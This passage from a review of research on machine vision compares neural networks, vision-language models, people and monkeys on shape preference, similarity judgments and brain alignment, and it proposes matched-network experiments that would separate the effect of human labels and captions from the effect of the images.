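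In the experiments with two features, the network had more training than people did. People saw 300 training pictures, while the network trained on 2,000 until it stopped improving. Malhotra and colleagues accept that with much more practice, some people might learn features such as patch size. But more training alone would not explain why the network preferred the second feature from the start.

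The same pattern appeared in networks trained from scratch. These networks had never seen a human photograph or caption, and the experimenters had assigned the categories, so the networks could not have acquired a human preference. Yet they became selective for features that people could not learn. Their selectivity must therefore come from the architecture and the statistics of the training pictures.

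The result is less decisive for networks that have learned from human labels. Earlier training on ImageNet did not make the network favour shape in the new task. Malhotra and colleagues also tested a network trained on the repainted photographs that Geirhos and colleagues had used to encourage reliance on shape. It used shape more, but still favoured the second feature when that feature was more predictive, even when only the last of its 50 layers could change. So a preference from earlier training can affect what a network learns next without limiting its learning the way people's preferences limit theirs.

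A network trained on captions or human judgments might still acquire a stronger preference from them. Further training could hide that preference, because it rewards the network for using whatever predicts the labels. This problem doesn't arise when vision-language models learn a new name from a prompt, since their weights stay the same. These models generally prefer shape in such tests, and that preference could come from captions, but they were also trained on far more pictures than Malhotra and colleagues' networks.

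### The dimensions of similarity

People may also resemble networks in how they judge similarity. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places the rocks as points in a space so that similar ones are close together. They rotated and stretched this space to fit one based on human ratings, then compared the two dimension by dimension.

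GPT-4o's dimensions correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness, 0.86 for grain size and 0.91 for shininess. A ResNet-50 without language training also recovered these three dimensions well, so recovering them doesn't seem to require captions. But for red-green hue, the correlation was 0.75 for the best vision-language model, about 0.01 for ResNet-50 and 0.09 for a version of CLIP.

That looks like an effect of language, although CLIP also learned from captions. The method also differed, because the vision-language models gave ratings while Sanders and colleagues measured distances between the other networks' internal representations. A low correlation does not prove that a model lacks a dimension, since GPT-4o's correlation for hue was 0.32 in a space with eight dimensions and 0.80 when the researchers started from ten.

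Sanders and colleagues next used the spaces in Nosofsky's similarity model to predict how people would classify 120 rocks. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's answers better than the space from people's own similarity ratings, perhaps because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which made the human space noisy. This result doesn't show where the models' dimensions came from. A model trained on many descriptions of rocks could have learned how people compare them, but lightness and grain size may also stand out to any system that processes such pictures.

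Networks look less human when compared with brain recordings. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, van Dyck and Dobs (2026) ranked hundreds of categories by how selectively three people's visual cortex responded to them. The rankings agreed only moderately with those from networks. A few dimensions, mainly semantic, explained the cortex's selectivity, while the networks' selectivity depended on a larger number of mostly visual dimensions. If the networks had taken over human priorities, the match should have been closer.

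A network may not need labels or captions to resemble the brain. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained networks without either. To isolate the effect of the images, they trained three networks of the same design on 10 million images each, using a different type for each network (ordinary photographs, satellite images or pictures of cells). The type of image affected how well a network's activity predicted brain activity, and their largest network, trained on 1.7 billion ordinary photographs, predicted it best. This supports the idea that images alone can create a resemblance. But ordinary photographs differ from satellite images both in what they show and in who chose the view, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of natural statistics from that of human framing.

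Comparisons with monkeys are useful because monkeys don't learn from captions. In *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025) tested over 200 networks, as well as macaques, American children and adults, and members of the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. The three matching tasks concerned visual and semantic similarity, the regularity of shapes, and relations. As the tasks became more abstract, both networks and monkeys made choices less like those of human adults. The networks' internal representations still shared some structure with all the human groups.

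Language supervision affected how closely the networks matched people, as did architecture, scale and training method. This fits the idea that captions help pass on more abstract preferences, while simpler ones arise without them. CLIP also came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' suppression tests, which fits the same idea. But networks trained on captions have often seen many more images, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of language.

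### Matched networks with and without human labels

To isolate the effect of labels, researchers could train two networks with the same architecture on the same images and crops. One would learn 1,000 human categories. The other would learn 1,000 categories of the same sizes, made by clustering the images according to the activity they produce in a network trained without labels. Both networks would have the same kind of task, unlike Yamamoto and colleagues' two groups, and would differ only in the source of their labels.

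Captions would need a similar control. One network could learn from ordinary captions and another from edited ones that mentioned colour wherever the originals mentioned shape. If the second network came to favour colour, the captions would have determined its preference, but if both networks favoured shape, the preference would have to come from the images or the architecture.

The researchers would then compare the networks with people in cue conflicts and suppression tests, using objects that neither network had seen. If the network trained on human labels were more like people, the researchers could look for features that it represented differently from the other network, and ablate them. For example, it might represent overall shape more strongly. If removing that representation made its answers like the other network's, and removing random directions of the same size did not, then its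 more human-like selectivity would depend on a feature it had learned from human labels. If its answers stayed the same, the stronger representation of shape would probably be a by-product.

Even a network trained without labels could pick up human selectivity from the way people frame photographs. To test this, researchers could train one such network on photographs that people had taken and another on frames from cameras that moved through the same places without anyone aiming them. If only the first network favoured faces and centred objects, the framing would be the likely source, provided that faces were equally common in both sets.
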